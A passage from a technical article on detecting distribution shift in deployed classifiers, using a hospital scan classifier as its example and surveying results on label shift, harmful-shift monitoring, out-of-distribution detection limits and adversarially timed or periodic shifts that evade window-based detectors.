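The loss can be large. Suppose software reduces each scan to 100 independent measurements, each N(0,1) before the shift, and the monitor watches one weighted sum of them, scaled to have variance 1. A shift moves the vector of 100 means a distance of 1 in some direction. The KL divergence is 0.5 for the full data but 0.5 × cos²φ for the score, where φ is the angle between the shift and the direction of the score's weights. At 60 degrees the divergence is 0.125, and the delay at γ = 10,000 rises from 18 observations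 to 74. At 90 degrees the score's distribution doesn't change, so the monitor can't detect the shift. For a random direction, cos²φ averages 1/100, which gives an average divergence of 0.005. A shift with that divergence takes about 1,842 observations to detect.

A classifier's confidence can't show every shift, because the classifier learns to ignore whatever didn't help it predict the training labels. If the new scanner adds a faint artefact that the classifier ignores, the classifier's confidence will stay the same. The hospital may want this, as long as the artefact is harmless.

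### What covariate and label shift assumptions buy

Under covariate shift, the label probabilities for a given scan stay the same, so the second part of the KL divergence is zero. The shift is therefore visible in the inputs, and labels add no further evidence. This does not guarantee that any detector will find the shift quickly, because the shift may still have a fine pattern.

Under label shift, the classifier's predictions are usually enough to reveal the change. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia classifier that flags about 0.1% of patients for several months and then 5% in January. If pneumonia scans and healthy scans each look the same as before, the classifier still flags the same fraction of each group. Only the proportion of patients with pneumonia has changed, so it can be estimated from the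 share of patients flagged.

For example, suppose the hospital's classifier flags 90% of pneumonia scans and 10% of the others. If a fraction q of patients have pneumonia, the flagged share is

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

With pneumonia at 5%, the classifier flags 14% of scans. If the flagged share rises to 26%, the pneumonia rate q must have risen to 20%. With more classes, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix, which lists how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. Lipton and colleagues call this method black-box shift estimation. They prove that the class frequencies have changed if and only if the prediction frequencies have changed, provided that the matrix is invertible and the training data included every class that now occurs.

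Monitoring the predictions can even detect a shift sooner than monitoring the labels. A rise in pneumonia from 5% to 20% has a KL divergence of 0.140 in the diagnoses but only 0.050 in the flags, so at γ = 10,000 it takes about 66 diagnoses or 185 scans to detect. But at 20 confirmed diagnoses a day, collecting 66 takes more than three days, while 185 scans arrive in about nine hours. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) studies this sequential problem without access to the true labels.

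All this depends on how well the classifier separates the classes. With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever the two flagging rates differ, but a small difference makes detection slow and the estimate of q imprecise. If the classifier flags 50% of pneumonia scans and 40% of the others, the same outbreak raises the flagged share only from 40.5% to 42%. Detection then takes about 20,000 scans, twice as long as the clock. Estimating q also means dividing by 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) notes that inverting the matrix may also amplify slight errors in the matrix itself.

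The label shift assumption is the weakest point. Suppose pneumonia rises from 5% to 20% because of a new strain that looks fainter on scans, and the classifier flags only 30% of pneumonia cases. The flagged share is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 14%, the same as before. The error rate rises from 10% to 22%, but no monitor of the flagged share can detect the change.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that such combinations should be expected in medicine, because flu seasons change how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. They call the covariate and label shift assumptions unverifiable and often unrealistic. But an operator without labels has to assume something. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that missing labels don't limit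 a detector to covariate shift, particularly when the operator can make assumptions.

### Telling concept shift from a change in the inputs

A pure concept shift doesn't change the inputs, so detecting it requires labels. But labels are not enough to build a detector that always raises an alarm when the relation between scan and diagnosis changes and ignores every change in the scans themselves. As mentioned earlier, Hinder and colleagues showed that no universal detector of concept shift exists.

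They first prove that a stream has no concept shift exactly when label and time are conditionally independent given the input. In other words, once you have the scan, knowing its date doesn't help you predict the diagnosis. They then rely on a theorem from Shah and Peters (2018), *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. Suppose the conditioning variable is continuous and a test's false-alarm probability is at most α for every conditionally independent distribution. Then the test's power is at most α against every dependent distribution, whatever the sample size.

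Shah and Peters note that their theorem covers comparisons of two conditional distributions, such as the distribution of diagnoses given a scan, before and after a certain date. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves a version for two samples whose sizes are fixed in advance, a case the original theorem doesn't quite cover.

The fine patterns that prevent fast detection also explain this result. Suppose the input is a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we compare two streams.

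- In the first, the scores keep their distribution but every label flips at some moment. This is a concept shift.
- In the second, only scores whose nth binary digit is 0 occur before that moment, and only scores whose nth digit is 1 occur after it. The label follows the old rule if the digit is 0 and the flipped rule if it is 1.

The labelling rule in the second stream never changes, so the stream has only a covariate shift, and the detector may raise an alarm there with probability at most α. As n grows, the digit pattern becomes too fine for the detector to pick up. By the same cancellation as for the sine shifts, the probability of an alarm on the second stream by any given deadline approaches the probability for the first stream, which is therefore also at most α. The argument doesn't require the labels to flip completely, so it works for any other change of rule.

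This limit is more severe than the one on delay because a detector that ignores every possible covariate shift has no useful power against any concept shift, not just some.

The solution is to restrict the covariate shifts that the detector must ignore. If the inputs take only a few values, the operator can compare the labels separately for each value. Smoothness assumptions also help, because they exclude labelling rules that depend on a distant digit. If the operator knows that the inputs haven't changed, any change in the pairs of input and label must be a concept shift, and an ordinary detector on the pairs is enough. *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) warns that without this knowledge, such a test may reject solely because the inputs changed.

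Many existing detectors monitor a model's errors and treat a rise as a sign of concept shift. Hinder and colleagues prove that this method can both miss concept shifts and raise false alarms. A model that is too simple may fit the old and new rules equally badly, so its error rate stays the same. The error rate may also rise when only the inputs change, because more of them are cases the model gets wrong.

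In the experiments, one of the better combinations of model and detector caught the concept shift in 99% of streams built from one synthetic dataset, 84% of those built from electricity prices, and 1% of those built from another synthetic dataset. Another combination raised false alarms in an average of 5.4 of the 7 stretches of electricity data in which nothing had changed.

### Detecting harm instead of change

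A rise in errors caused only by a change in the inputs is a false alarm for someone looking for concept shift, but the hospital will want to know about it. This suggests defining the shift class as every shift that raises the error rate above a stated limit, whatever the cause.

The size of an input shift is a poor guide to how it affects a model's error rate. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, gives the example of an income classifier trained on census data from California. The inputs in Washington, D.C., and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts, but the classifier's error rate falls from 17.1% to 14.9% in D.C. and rises to 27.8% in South Dakota.

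Podkopaev and Ramdas detect harmful shifts in three steps.

1. Before deployment, use a labelled sample to compute an upper confidence bound on the normal error rate.
2. As new labels arrive, keep updating a lower confidence bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. This bound must hold at all times at once.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a chosen tolerance.

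The false-alarm probability is at most the sum of the probabilities that the two bounds fail. This holds for any drift in the distribution, provided that the observations are independent and the loss is bounded (for example, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise).

In one experiment, researchers corrupted images of handwritten digits and checked whether a neural network's error rate had risen by ten percentage points. Only displacing the digits was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest corruption to a person.

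The average in step 2 can make the method slow to detect a shift after a long quiet period. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 4,000 labels and then jumps to 20%, with a tolerance of five points. Even if both bounds are exact, the average needs another 2,000 labels to reach 10%. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention the usual remedy of starting a new test at every observation, which gives an average run length of at least 1/δ if each test has a false-alarm probability of δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives another method for harmful shifts, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in the error rate.

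When labels are available, defining the class of shifts by harm works well. The class includes arbitrarily fine patterns, as long as they cause errors, and it still has a uniform delay bound, such as the 480 labels computed earlier for a rise in the error rate from 5% to at least 10%.

### Estimating the error rate without labels

When labels arrive too late, an operator can try to estimate the errors from the inputs. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues do this in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) by training a second model to predict the first model's error on each input. The second model only has to rank high errors above low ones reasonably well, even if its predictions are inaccurate. Inputs whose predicted error is above a threshold count as suspect. Using labelled data, they choose the threshold so that the first model has a high error on at least 80% of suspect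 inputs. After deployment, they track the share of suspect inputs.

Suppose that 10% of the hospital's calibration scans are suspect. The classifier gets some of these wrong, amounting to 8% of all scans, and gets the rest right, amounting to 2% of all scans. After deployment, the suspect share rises to 25%. If suspect scans that the classifier gets right still make up at most 2% of all scans, it must be wrong on at least 23% of all scans.

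The guarantee against false alarms assumes that easy inputs that look difficult never become more common, on average, than they were in calibration. A new scanner that makes every image look difficult, but whose images the classifier still handles well, would violate this assumption and could cause a false alarm. In Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, the assumption holds only about half the time, though the violations are small, often under one percentage point. A tolerance larger than the violation restores the guarantee, but measuring the violation requires labels.

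In tests on more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, using estimated errors in place of true ones, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The first method did well given that the error predictions explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the true errors.

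Natural shifts were harder to detect. For income classifiers moved between US states and years, the method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came about 430 observations after the shift.

Even when the assumption holds, it does not bound the detection delay. If a revised guideline makes the classifier wrong on scans that never looked suspect, the suspect share stays the same and the detector raises no alarm. To detect the shift, we must also assume that new errors occur on inputs similar to those that were already difficult for the model. This is plausible for blurred images or an under-represented group of patients, but not for a change in the guideline.

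*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that keep adapting to unlabelled data after deployment. It replaces the second model with the classifier's uncertainty, measured as one minus its highest class probability. Its assumption is somewhat weaker, because it allows more inputs that only look difficult as long as the method misses at least as many real errors. But if every label flips, the uncertainty doesn't change either.

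### Adding a few true labels

A small number of labels removes the need for such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label the unlabelled inputs, then corrects the result with a few true labels.

For example, suppose the labelling model's answers give an error rate of 8% across thousands of scans. On a small set with true labels, its answers give 7%, while the true rate is 11%. The corrected estimate is 8 + (11 − 7), or 12%. Averaged over repeated samples, this estimate equals the true error rate however bad the labelling model is, so the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on the model's quality. If every label flips, the correction term changes to reflect it. A good labelling model makes the estimate less noisy, so the alarm comes sooner.

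The corrected method raises the alarm modestly sooner than using only the true labels. In an image experiment with one labelled and fifteen unlabelled images per step, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The corrected method raised the alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only method at about step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free method raised no alarm during the experiment. When Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model answering questions, the limit was crossed at step 280. The corrected method raised the alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only method at about step 530. These figures are for a lenient false-alarm probability of 25%.

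Unlabelled inputs can also help an operator decide when to pay for labels. Cao considers a monitor that may request labels for only a fraction b of inputs while all is well, but as many as it likes after a shift. If it bases its requests only on earlier labels, the worst-case delay is at least about

ln γ / KL + 1/b,

where KL compares the new error rate with the permitted limit. The second term arises because the shift may come just after a request, leaving the monitor to wait for the next one. For a rise from 5% to 10% with b at 1%, the formula gives 446 + 100 = 546 scans, assuming that each label arrives as soon as the monitor requests it. The result holds to first order for large γ and requires the stricter limit on early false alarms, because a bound on the average run length alone allows a rule much like the earlier coin toss to avoid the wait.

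If the harmful shift also changes the inputs, the monitor can start requesting labels as soon as the inputs look unusual. In a model with normally distributed inputs, Cao shows that this removes the 1/b term to first order. However, a harmless change in the inputs may lead the monitor to request nearly every label. If only the labels change, Cao proves that the monitor cannot avoid the wait by using the inputs.

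## Flagging single inputs instead of a changed stream

A monitor that requests labels when an input looks unusual has to judge that input on its own. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The detector learns from clean inputs, drawn from the pre-change distribution P, and then accepts or flags each new input. If someone sends an X-ray of a hand to the hospital's chest classifier, the hospital wants that image flagged, even if no more hand X-rays follow.

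A rule that flags single inputs can raise an alarm at the first shifted observation, and no shift detector can react faster. But it has low sensitivity to small shifts because it doesn't combine evidence from several observations. For an average run length of 10,000, the rule may flag only one clean input in 10,000. If clean scores follow N(0,1), the threshold is 3.72. After a shift to N(1,1), only 0.33% of scores exceed this threshold, so the expected delay is about 306 observations, compared with about 15 for CUSUM. After a shift to N(5,1), 90% exceed it, so the first shifted observation usually raises the alarm.

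### The no-free-lunch theorem

For any detector and any P, there is a distribution Q of unusual inputs, called an out-distribution, on which the detector does no better than guessing. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved an early result of this kind in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) give a three-step proof in *GradPCA*.

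1. Let F be the set of inputs that the detector flags. It wrongly flags a share P(F) of clean inputs and correctly flags a share Q(F) of outliers.
2. Suppose the next input is equally likely to be clean or an outlier. The probability of a mistake is then ½P(F) + ½(1 − Q(F)), or ½(1 + P(F) − Q(F)).
3. Choose Q so that Q(F) is no larger than P(F). The probability of a mistake is now at least ½, as with a coin toss.

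The theorem matters because Q can satisfy step 3 and still be very different from P. Q equal to P would also satisfy it, but then there would be nothing to detect. Suppose the detector accepts 95% of clean scans, and a software fault sends one of those accepted scans repeatedly. The total variation distance between P and Q is 1 if P is continuous, yet the detector never flags the repeated scan, and its probability of a mistake is 52.5%. A stream detector that looks for repeats would find the fault at the second scan.

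As in the theorem for streams, Q depends on the detector, so a detector may still work well for a restricted set of out-distributions. Seleznova and colleagues restrict the problem by counting an input as an outlier only if it lies outside the support of P, roughly the set of inputs P can produce. The repeated scan is then no longer an outlier. The advantage is that whether a scan is an outlier no longer depends on Q.

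They also prove that some outliers can be identified whatever Q is. Suppose software computes several measurements from each scan, and one weighted sum of them is always zero under P. If the measurements vary continuously with the scan, any scan with a nonzero sum must lie outside the support. A scan with a sum of zero may still be an outlier. The test requires knowing that the sum is always zero under P, which a finite sample can't prove.

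### Learning which inputs to accept

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study when a detector can learn to flag single inputs from clean data. The learner is given a class of possible pairs (P, Q), but not the true pair, and it trains only on samples from P. After training, a fraction p of new inputs come from Q. The error rate is the share of all new inputs that the detector misclassifies.

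Detection is uniformly learnable if, for any target error rate and confidence level, the same number of clean samples is enough for every pair in the class. It is non-uniformly learnable if the learner can always reach the target, but the number of samples it needs depends on the pair and has no limit across the class. The difference is like that between uniform and pointwise delay guarantees, except that a non-uniform learner must also determine when it has enough data.

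The basic procedure accepts an input only if no pair that fits the clean sample could produce it as an outlier. It therefore never accepts an outlier, and its only mistakes are flagging clean inputs. For example, the clean sample might consist of the five scores 0.20, 0.24, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.52.

| Assumption | Scores the procedure accepts |
|---|---|
| The supports of P and Q don't overlap | only the five observed values |
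| The supports are more than 0.05 apart | 0.15 to 0.38, and 0.47 to 0.57 |
| The supports don't overlap, and the support of P is an interval | 0.20 to 0.52 |

A detector flags a new score of 0.42 but not 0.55 under the second assumption, and 0.55 but not 0.42 under the third. We can't tell from the five scores which assumption is right.

### Why separate supports are not enough

Under the first assumption, the procedure flags every new score if P is continuous, because no score repeats. Other learners can make fewer mistakes, but Garov and Chaudhuri prove that none can keep its error rate below a certain level for every pair, however many clean samples it uses.

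Suppose clean scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner stops after some number of samples. For any value y in that range, there is a second case in which the clean distribution P avoids a tiny interval around y and every outlier equals y. If the interval is short enough, uniform samples will almost certainly miss it, so the learner can't tell the two cases apart. If it accepts y in the first case, it accepts every outlier in the second. Since this holds for every y, a learner that is safe against all such outliers has to flag most clean scores.

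To put a number on this, let λ be the learner's worst error rate over all pairs. Accepting y in the second pair costs p, so the learner can accept y with probability at most λ/p. In the first pair, it then accepts at most a share λ/p of clean scores on average, which makes its error rate at least (1 − p)(1 − λ/p). This can't exceed λ, and rearranging gives

λ ≥ p(1 − p).

If 10% of inputs are outliers, the worst-case error rate is at least 9%. A rule that accepts every input has an error rate of 10%.

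### What a gap restores

Clean data become useful when there is a minimum gap between the supports. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the gap is more than 0.05, the detector can divide the range into 20 cells of width 0.05. One clean score in a cell is then enough to accept the whole cell, because no outlier can be within 0.05 of a clean score.

The detector then makes mistakes only on clean scores in cells it hasn't seen yet. After N clean samples, a cell with probability c adds c(1 − c)ᴺ to the expected share of such scores, which is at most 1/(eN), where e is about 2.718. The detector therefore flags at most 20/(eN) of clean scans on average. After one day's 500 scans, this bound is 1.5%. Lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 74,000 scans, or five months of clean data.

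The number of cells grows very quickly with the dimension d. Garov and Chaudhuri's proof uses up to (2√d × R/τ)ᵈ cells, where R is the largest distance between two clean inputs and τ is the gap. When R/τ is 20 and d is 10, this upper bound is about 10²¹.

A uniform guarantee requires a bound on R. Without the bound, clean data might lie on many small islands that are far apart. Suppose 2N islands are clean and N hold outliers. After N clean samples, at least half of the clean probability lies on unseen islands, which the learner can't distinguish from the outlier islands. It can flag all the unseen islands and lose at least (1 − p)/2, or accept them all and lose p. When at most a third of inputs are outliers, no learner with a fixed sample size has a better worst case than accepting everything.

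A non-uniform guarantee is still possible because any single P has nearly all its probability within some finite distance. The learner first estimates that distance. About 148 samples are enough to find, with 97.5% confidence, a range that misses at most 2.5% of clean inputs. The learner then calculates how many more samples it needs to cover that range.

### Smooth densities and convex supports

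A smoothness limit can replace the gap. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, which limits the difference in a density between two points to a constant times a power of the distance between them. A slope limit is the case where the power is 1.

If the outliers have such a density and the supports don't overlap, outliers must be rare near any clean input. For example, if the slope is at most 20, the outlier density is zero at every clean score and at most 0.05 within 0.0025 of a clean score. A detector that accepts each cell of width 0.0025 containing a clean score accepts at most 5% of outliers. But there are 400 cells instead of 20, so the detector needs twenty times as much clean data for the same bound on false flags. If P has the smooth density instead, clean inputs must be rare near outliers, and the detector accepts only cells with enough clean samples.

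A detector that assumes the support of P is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, works very well in one dimension. It accepts every score between the lowest and highest of N clean scores. For any continuous P, it flags on average 2/(N + 1) of new clean scores, so about 20,000 clean scans reduce false flags to one in 10,000.

In two dimensions the same idea can fail completely. If nearly all clean inputs lie exactly on a circle, the detector accepts only inputs inside the polygon whose corners are the observed points, and almost every new clean input falls outside it. Requiring P to have a density rules out this case but still allows a very thin ring, which can take arbitrarily many samples to learn.

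Ordinary data in many dimensions cause the same problem. Suppose each scan gives 100 independent N(0,1) measurements. A new scan typically lies about 10 units from the centre. A set of 10,000 earlier scans reaches only about 4 units in that direction, so the new scan lies outside the region they span. The detector would therefore flag nearly every clean scan.

| Assumption, besides separate supports | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
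|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Known minimum gap | yes | if the clean support has bounded size |
| Known smoothness of either density | yes | if the clean support has bounded size |
| Convex clean support, one dimension | yes | yes |
| Convex clean support, two or more dimensions | no | no |
| The same, and P has a density | yes | no, even with bounded size |

### Earlier impossibility results

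Garov and Chaudhuri build on a 2024 paper by Fang, Li and colleagues, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 paper. Fang and colleagues first show that detection isn't learnable over all pairs of distributions P and Q, because P and Q may overlap. Suppose P is N(0,1) and Q is N(2,1). The best threshold is 1 if half the inputs are outliers and 3.3 if only 1% are. Clean data don't reveal that fraction, so the learner can't choose between the two thresholds.

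Even when P and Q don't overlap, detection is still not learnable if the set of available detectors has a finite VC dimension, some detector in it accepts infinitely many inputs, and every input is flagged by some detector. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a set of detectors can split into accepted and flagged in every possible way. A finite VC dimension makes ordinary supervised learning possible, but here it can mean that the available detectors are too simple to follow the boundary between P and Q.

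Garov and Chaudhuri's result for separate supports shows that more flexible detectors or more data would not help, because it covers every possible detector and any sample size. It also disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper that detection is learnable whenever the set of detectors is simple enough for supervised learning and contains a nearly ideal detector for each pair. In their counterexample, each detector flags a single value between 0 and 1 and accepts the rest. A nearly ideal detector exists for each pair, but a learner can't tell from clean data which value to flag.

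Fang and colleagues also show when detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible clean distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each clean distribution has a single detector that is nearly ideal for every Q that might accompany it. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

### Learning from unlabelled live data

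Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a detector might do better by updating itself on the inputs it receives after deployment. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a limit on this approach.

Suppose the hospital's detector resets its threshold using unlabelled scans, and more of them now have high scores. The scores of clean scans may have drifted upwards, or 10% of the scans may be outliers whose scores look like the top 5% of clean ones. If the scores have the same distribution in both cases, the detector will choose its threshold in the same way.

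Let d be the share of outliers it flags in the second case. It also flags 0.05d of the clean scans, so it flags 0.1d + 0.9 × 0.05d = 0.145d of all scans. In the first case, all of these flags are false, so d can be at most 34% if false flags are to stay at or below 5% of scans. More unlabelled data can't raise this limit, but labels for some of the high-scoring scans could.

### Why detectors do well on benchmarks

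Despite these theorems, OOD detectors often do reasonably well on standard tests. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random outlier as more unusual than a random clean input, so guessing gives 0.5. Seleznova and colleagues' method, GradPCA, averages 0.90 on outliers from four image collections with a classifier trained only on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

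Garov and Chaudhuri offer two explanations for the practical success. Benchmark outliers may lie far from the clean images, especially in the internal features of a well-trained network, and the tests measure average performance on outliers that nobody chose to defeat the detector. Both seem plausible, but they don't measure this gap in any benchmark, and they acknowledge that their theorems don't yet explain the success. A gap alone can hardly explain it, since there are 10²¹ cells in only ten dimensions.

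GradPCA uses a more specific structure in the gradients of the network's output, which describe how the output would respond to small changes in the network's weights. For clean images, these gradients lie close to a space with roughly one dimension per class, even though the network may have millions of weights. GradPCA flags images whose gradients point out of that space.

But this structure depends on the network. With a similar classifier that had first trained on a larger image collection, average AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.82 for GradPCA and from 0.90 to 0.66 for GradOrth, a competing method. A detector with a good AUROC can still make many mistakes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images, GradPCA missed 37% of outliers with the first classifier and 66% with the second. At the hospital, that threshold would produce 25 false flags a day.

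### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most detectors measure the wrong thing, which is a more basic problem than weak scores. Most reuse a classifier that has learned only to tell its own classes apart. Some check whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and others check whether the classifier is unsure of the label. Neither check determines whether the input comes from another distribution.

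For the first kind, they trained a network that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The features that separate cats from vehicles also fit dogs, and a standard distance-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both clean images and outliers, which no real detector could do, to see how much of the failure comes from the features themselves. On a difficult ImageNet benchmark, the error (one minus the AUROC) was more than 5% even with features from a very large model. They call this error irreducible, though a nonlinear classifier might reduce it.

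They also found that keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the distance-based detector's AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of outliers made detection worse on others. This resembles Janssen's bound, under which a test can be powerful in only a few directions.

Detectors based on uncertainty wrongly flag clean images that show several objects, because more than one label fits, and wrongly accept outliers that the classifier labels confidently. Across 14 ImageNet models, detectors with thresholds set to accept 95% of clean images also accepted more than 60% of outliers on average. Detection was worse for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96% accurate on its own data, but a detector based on its uncertainty missed more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

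How much this matters depends on whether the flag is meant to catch likely errors or inputs from a new distribution. An operator who wants to know when the classifier may be wrong will probably welcome a flag on an ambiguous image, even if the image comes from P. One of the two language datasets poses the same task as the training data, so a flag there may be unnecessary if the model still answers correctly. The dogs are a problem either way, because the classifier has no correct label for them.

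Estimating the density of clean data doesn't remove the difficulty. A generative model can give outliers a higher density than its training images, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute to errors in the fitted model. Li and colleagues show that even a perfectly estimated density can be the wrong score. Suppose clean data are N(0,1) and outliers are N(2,1). Flagging inputs with a low clean density flags values far from zero on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. Flagging high values instead gives 0.921, the best possible for these outliers, but only 0.079 for outliers from N(−2,1).

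Other common remedies have similar limits. Averaging over several plausible models works less well as clean data accumulate, because the models' predictions converge, even on outliers. Training the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on example outliers improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but it reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered images of the known classes, which a hospital would usually prefer the classifier to handle.

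The most direct remedy is to add an "anything else" class and train the classifier on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra examples. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as outliers but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

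## When an opponent chooses the shift or its timing

A person who causes a shift might react to the monitor, unlike a new scanner. Suppose a clinic that refers patients to the hospital earns money from pneumonia treatment, so it alters its scans to make the classifier find pneumonia more often. Such an opponent may be able to choose the post-change distribution, decide when the change starts and how it unfolds, and learn how the detector works.

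None of these powers worsens the limit for the unrestricted class, because the clock's delay is at most γ whatever the opponent does. But some of them can break a guarantee for a restricted class.

### What each power changes

A uniform guarantee allows for an opponent who chooses the distribution, but a pointwise guarantee gives no protection if the opponent learns γ before choosing the shift. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an opponent who knows γ and chooses a Q closer to P as γ increases. Once the KL divergence is about 1/γ, even a CUSUM detector that knows Q has a delay proportional to γ. The delay is about 0.46γ when the divergence is exactly 1/γ.

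An opponent who knows the detector can't weaken a uniform guarantee. This knowledge also helps little when the shift can be a very fine pattern, since a pattern drawn at random is already hard to detect. It helps most when the detector has a few blind spots that an accidental shift would probably miss. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes opponents who submit test inputs to a classifier, watch its answers and change their behaviour accordingly. The resulting shift depends on the deployed model, so experience with accidental shifts is a poor guide to it. In the paper's simulated attacks, conventional detectors that used few labels missed the shift.

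An opponent who sees the clock's inspections, which come every twenty days, can start a shift just after one and have the full twenty days before the next, twice the average wait for an accidental shift. If inspections instead happen at random, with probability 1/10,000 after each scan, the average wait is twenty days whether the shift is accidental or deliberate, and the opponent can never be sure that the next few days will pass without an inspection.

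The delay criterion determines whether a guarantee covers the choice of starting time. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, models the start as a decision that may depend on all the data so far. Lorden's criterion takes the worst-case delay over all such decisions, while Pollak's assumes that the start is independent of the data. Lorden's is the right criterion for an opponent who can see the scores, though it can look too pessimistic for a scanner replacement. Moustakides also warns that simulations with an arbitrary starting time favour detectors that rely on the start being independent of the data.

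The opponent's most damaging power is control over how the change unfolds, which removes the uniform guarantee for data with finitely many values. Suppose the monitor records only whether each score is above or below its usual median, so that the clean data are fair coin tosses. If the distribution must stay the same after the shift, the largest possible changes are to all heads or all tails, and a detector can find either in about 15 observations at γ = 10,000. Now suppose the opponent can fix each result separately in advance. Each toss is still as far from a fair coin as possible, but if the opponent chose the sequence by tossing a fair coin, the data would have the same distribution as clean data. The expected delay, averaged over all such sequences, is therefore at least γ, so at least one sequence must take that long to detect.

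### Changes that two-window detectors miss

Many detectors used in practice compare data from two time windows and raise an alarm if the two differ enough. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) identify which changes escape this comparison. They remove sampling noise by letting the sampling rate grow without limit, so that the data in each window determine its average distribution exactly. They prove that the detector then misses a change if and only if the two windows in every compared pair have the same average distribution.

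The condition depends only on the windows, so a better distance measure doesn't help, however much the alternating distributions differ.

| Windows compared | Changes missed without sampling noise |
|---|---|
| Two adjacent sliding windows of equal length | any change that repeats with the window's length as its period |
| A fixed reference and a sliding window | any change after the reference that repeats with the sliding window's period and has the reference's average |
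| All earlier data and a sliding window | any change within the initial reference, if the distribution then stays at its average |

Repetition can hide a change. If data differ between weekdays and weekends, a window of exactly one week still contains each day of the week once, wherever it starts. Any two such windows therefore look alike, even if Saturday's data are very different from Friday's.

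Hinder and colleagues tested this on synthetic streams of 1,000 samples, each containing a change, with a sliding window of 100 and an initial reference of 100 or 150. They ran each combination 500 times, compared the windows with an MMD test and recorded the smallest p-value in each stream, which should be near zero if the detector works. The table gives the 10th to 90th percentile range of these values.

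| Stream | Fixed, 100 | Fixed, 150 | Growing, 100 | Growing, 150 | Two sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.28–0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27–0.39 |
| Irregular for 100, then constant | 0.31–0.59 | 0.31–0.54 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.00 |
| Irregular for 150, then constant | 0.00 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24–0.45 | 0.00 |
| Irregular for 100, then periodic | 0.26–0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
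| Irregular for 150, then periodic | 0.00 | 0.22–0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00 |

The theory predicted all of these results except the success of the fixed reference of 150 in the first row. That reference succeeds because it holds one and a half cycles, so its average differs from that of a full cycle. The consistently high p-values could also be a warning sign, because an unchanging stream would probably produce at least one low p-value by chance among so many comparisons.

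The flaw is narrower if monitoring begins with clean data. The theorem then implies that two adjacent sliding windows detect every change in the noise-free limit, because they cover the start of the cycle. With real data, they can detect the change only at that point, and waiting longer adds no evidence. A fixed clean reference can miss a change indefinitely, but only one whose average over each window equals P. Such a change rearranges the usual data in time, so if the data include the classifier's errors, the average error rate over a window stays normal.

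Combining detectors helps, because the opponent must then find a change that all of them miss. But sliding windows of 100 and 150 observations, used together, still miss a change that repeats every 50 observations. Hinder and colleagues report that block-based detectors, which look for any change within a single window instead of comparing two averages, don't have this flaw. Block-based detectors can still miss very rapid alternation in a finite sample, and the coin example shows that no detector can find every pattern.

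### Gradual and periodic changes as a restricted class

An operator can recover a delay bound by restricting how a change may unfold. The simplest restriction is that every post-change distribution must differ from P in the same direction and by at least a minimum amount. A CUSUM detector built for the least favourable of these distributions then retains its delay guarantee even if the distribution keeps changing.

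A gradual change starts out smaller than any minimum shift size, so the class of allowed changes has to specify how fast it grows. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) covers changes that follow a known course, such as exponential growth in the mean of a normal distribution.

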